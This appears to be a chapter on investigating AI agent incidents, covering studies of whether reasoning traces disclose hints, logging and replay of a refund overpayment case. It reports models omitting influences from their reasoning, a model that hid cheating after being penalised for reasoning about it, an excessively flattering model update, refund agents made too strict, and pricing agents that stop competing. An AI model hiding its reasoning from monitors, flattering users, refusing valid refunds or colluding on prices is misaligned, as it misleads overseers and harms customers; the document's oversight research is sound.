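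Researchers often use hints to test whether a model's written reasoning discloses what influenced its answer. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint added, such as a remark that a professor favours answer B. If the model switches to B, the hint presumably influenced it, and the researchers check whether the reasoning mentions the hint. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran such an experiment in 2025. According to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), reasoning models acknowledged relying on the hint less than 20% of the time.

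*Lie to Me* (2026) reports a hint experiment that compared models' reasoning with their final answers. These are the three models with the widest gaps between the two.

| Model | Reasoning that mentioned the hint | Answers that mentioned the hint |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 97.8% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.8% | 5.3% |

The results varied widely between model families, so neither experiment gives a rate that holds for all of them. But a company that ran one of these three models and stored only the answers would have lost nearly every mention of the hint. Models were also less likely to acknowledge hints that worked through social pressure than hints that invited them to break a rule. That could matter for an agent that reads pleading emails from customers.

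Other experiments compare the reasoning with the result. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) trained models on school mathematics, where software can check each step. Models trained on valid examples nearly always paired correct answers with valid reasoning on familiar kinds of problem, but on the hardest problems, 31.6% of their correct answers came with invalid reasoning. Models trained on reasoning swapped between unrelated problems still correctly answered 82% of the problems that resembled their training, but never wrote a valid solution. A correct answer therefore does not guarantee that the reasoning printed above it is sound, especially on unusually hard problems. The paper notes that it did not measure whether the text faithfully recorded how the model reached its answer.

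*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) tested nine open-weight models on seven sets of problems. The researchers used each model's internal activity to estimate when it had settled on an answer, then compared that with the point where the answer appeared in the text. The two often differed, most commonly because the model settled on an answer early and kept writing. The estimate is indirect, and the models were much smaller than today's leading ones.

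Some evidence also favours written reasoning. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites 2025 work that found reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task. An agent that planned a complicated fraud might have to write the plan down. Converting `4800` into a payment takes very little reasoning, so what the payment agent's model wrote about it would be weaker evidence.

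Regulators could make a model's written reasoning less reliable by relying on it too heavily. Ezell and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which penalising a model for reasoning about cheating led it to hide the behaviour. If authorities fined companies over incriminating reasoning, companies might train their models to write reasoning that looks more innocent, whether or not the agents behaved any better.

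In 2025 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each gave customers summaries of some models' reasoning instead of the full text. Staufer and colleagues found that six of the 30 agents showed summarised reasoning without a detailed trace of tool use. The shop can capture only what its supplier sends, so an authority that wanted the original would need the power to get it from the supplier. Whoever runs an open-weight model, by contrast, receives everything it generates.

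### Harm after the trace ends

Some of the harm from the kettle refund, like the clinic patient's illness, may come after the trace ends. The customer's bank might suspect fraud and freeze the account, causing a rent payment to fail. The landlord, who never dealt with the shop, would then lose money too, and somebody would have to ask the customer to learn of the loss. Rao and colleagues cite research suggesting that delayed and widely spread effects may require tracking over a long period, which involves much more than storing traces.

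Harm can also be too small to notice at any one company. Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all the 30 agents depend on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini models, so a single model update can change how thousands of companies' agents behave. Ezell and colleagues describe an April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering. OpenAI suspected that the problem came from a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial.

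Suppose a similar update made refund agents slightly too strict, and 1,000 shops each wrongly refused three more customers a week. That would be 3,000 people in total, but to each shop the increase would look like normal variation. An authority that received weekly refusal counts from all the shops could notice the rise, and the model-version field would point towards the update. A common format would help, provided somebody had the right to combine the data.

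Other collective effects would be hard to see even in the combined data. If rival shops use agents to set their prices, each agent may learn that undercutting the others starts a price war, and they may all stop cutting prices. Every trace would show an agent responding sensibly to its competitors, yet customers would pay more than they would have without the agents. No trace records the lower price that shops would have charged, so an economist would have to estimate it.

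### What a careful company would have done

If the shop sued the payment agent's supplier for negligence, the court would have to compare what the supplier did with what a reasonably careful supplier would have done. A trace provides evidence only of what the supplier did. It might show that the payment agent accepted `4800` without a unit, but not whether other suppliers reject such requests, what a check would have cost, or whether anyone had warned the supplier about similar mistakes.

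A written policy helps only a little. If the shop barred refunds above the original price, a trace with the right fields could show that the agent broke that rule. But Zhao points out that a finding about a company's own policy does not decide liability. A careless company might have no such rule, and breaking an unusually strict one is not necessarily negligent.

### What replaying an incident can recover

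Supporters of detailed logging can reply that investigators can do more than read the record. They can rerun the agent in the same situation, changing one thing at a time to see whether the outcome changes. In the hint experiments, researchers compare what the model does with and without the hint, which reveals an influence that the model's reasoning omits.

If the payment agent in the refund case overpaid in 40% of the runs without the word "pence" and in none of the runs with it, investigators would have good evidence that the missing unit mattered. They could also add a check that rejects amounts without a unit and measure how many errors it prevents. A court could then see how much this simple precaution would have achieved, but would still have to decide whether a careful supplier would have taken it.

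A replay needs much more than the default trace contains:

- the same version of the model, with the same settings
- the developer's instructions and everything else the model received, including notes from its memory
- the version of the harness and other code that the agent ran on
- the tools' original replies, or copies of the tools in the state they were in at the time
- an isolated environment, so that the test does not send another £4,800
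- enough computing time for many runs

Tool outputs are easy to overlook. Ezell and colleagues give the example of a customer service agent that usually gives good advice but sometimes cannot look up a customer's orders because it has reached a request limit. If investigators reran the request that led to a bad answer while the lookup was working, the agent might behave perfectly.

The model may also no longer be available. Suppliers withdraw old versions, and the outside researchers at OpenAI could not run the main model involved in the Hugging Face attack. A law could require suppliers to keep old versions available to investigators for some years. With open-weight models, anyone who saved the files can run the same version years later. The rival shop's agent would be one of the easiest to test once found, though it would be the hardest to notice.

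Even with everything in place, replaying a failure may not reproduce it. Steinder and Franke note that identical inputs can lead an agent down a different path on each run. Investigators therefore have to run the test many times and count how often the mistake occurs. If the payment agent makes the mistake in 1% of runs, the chance of seeing no mistakes in 100 runs is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Over 300 runs, it falls to about 5%. Repeated replays can show how likely the mistake was, but they cannot establish what happened inside the model on the day of the refund.

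In the kettle case, the investigators know what the refund agent sent, but nobody instrumented the payment agent's model call, so they would have to guess the exact text its model received. The original might survive in the model supplier's records, if the supplier keeps them and an authority asks for them before they are deleted.
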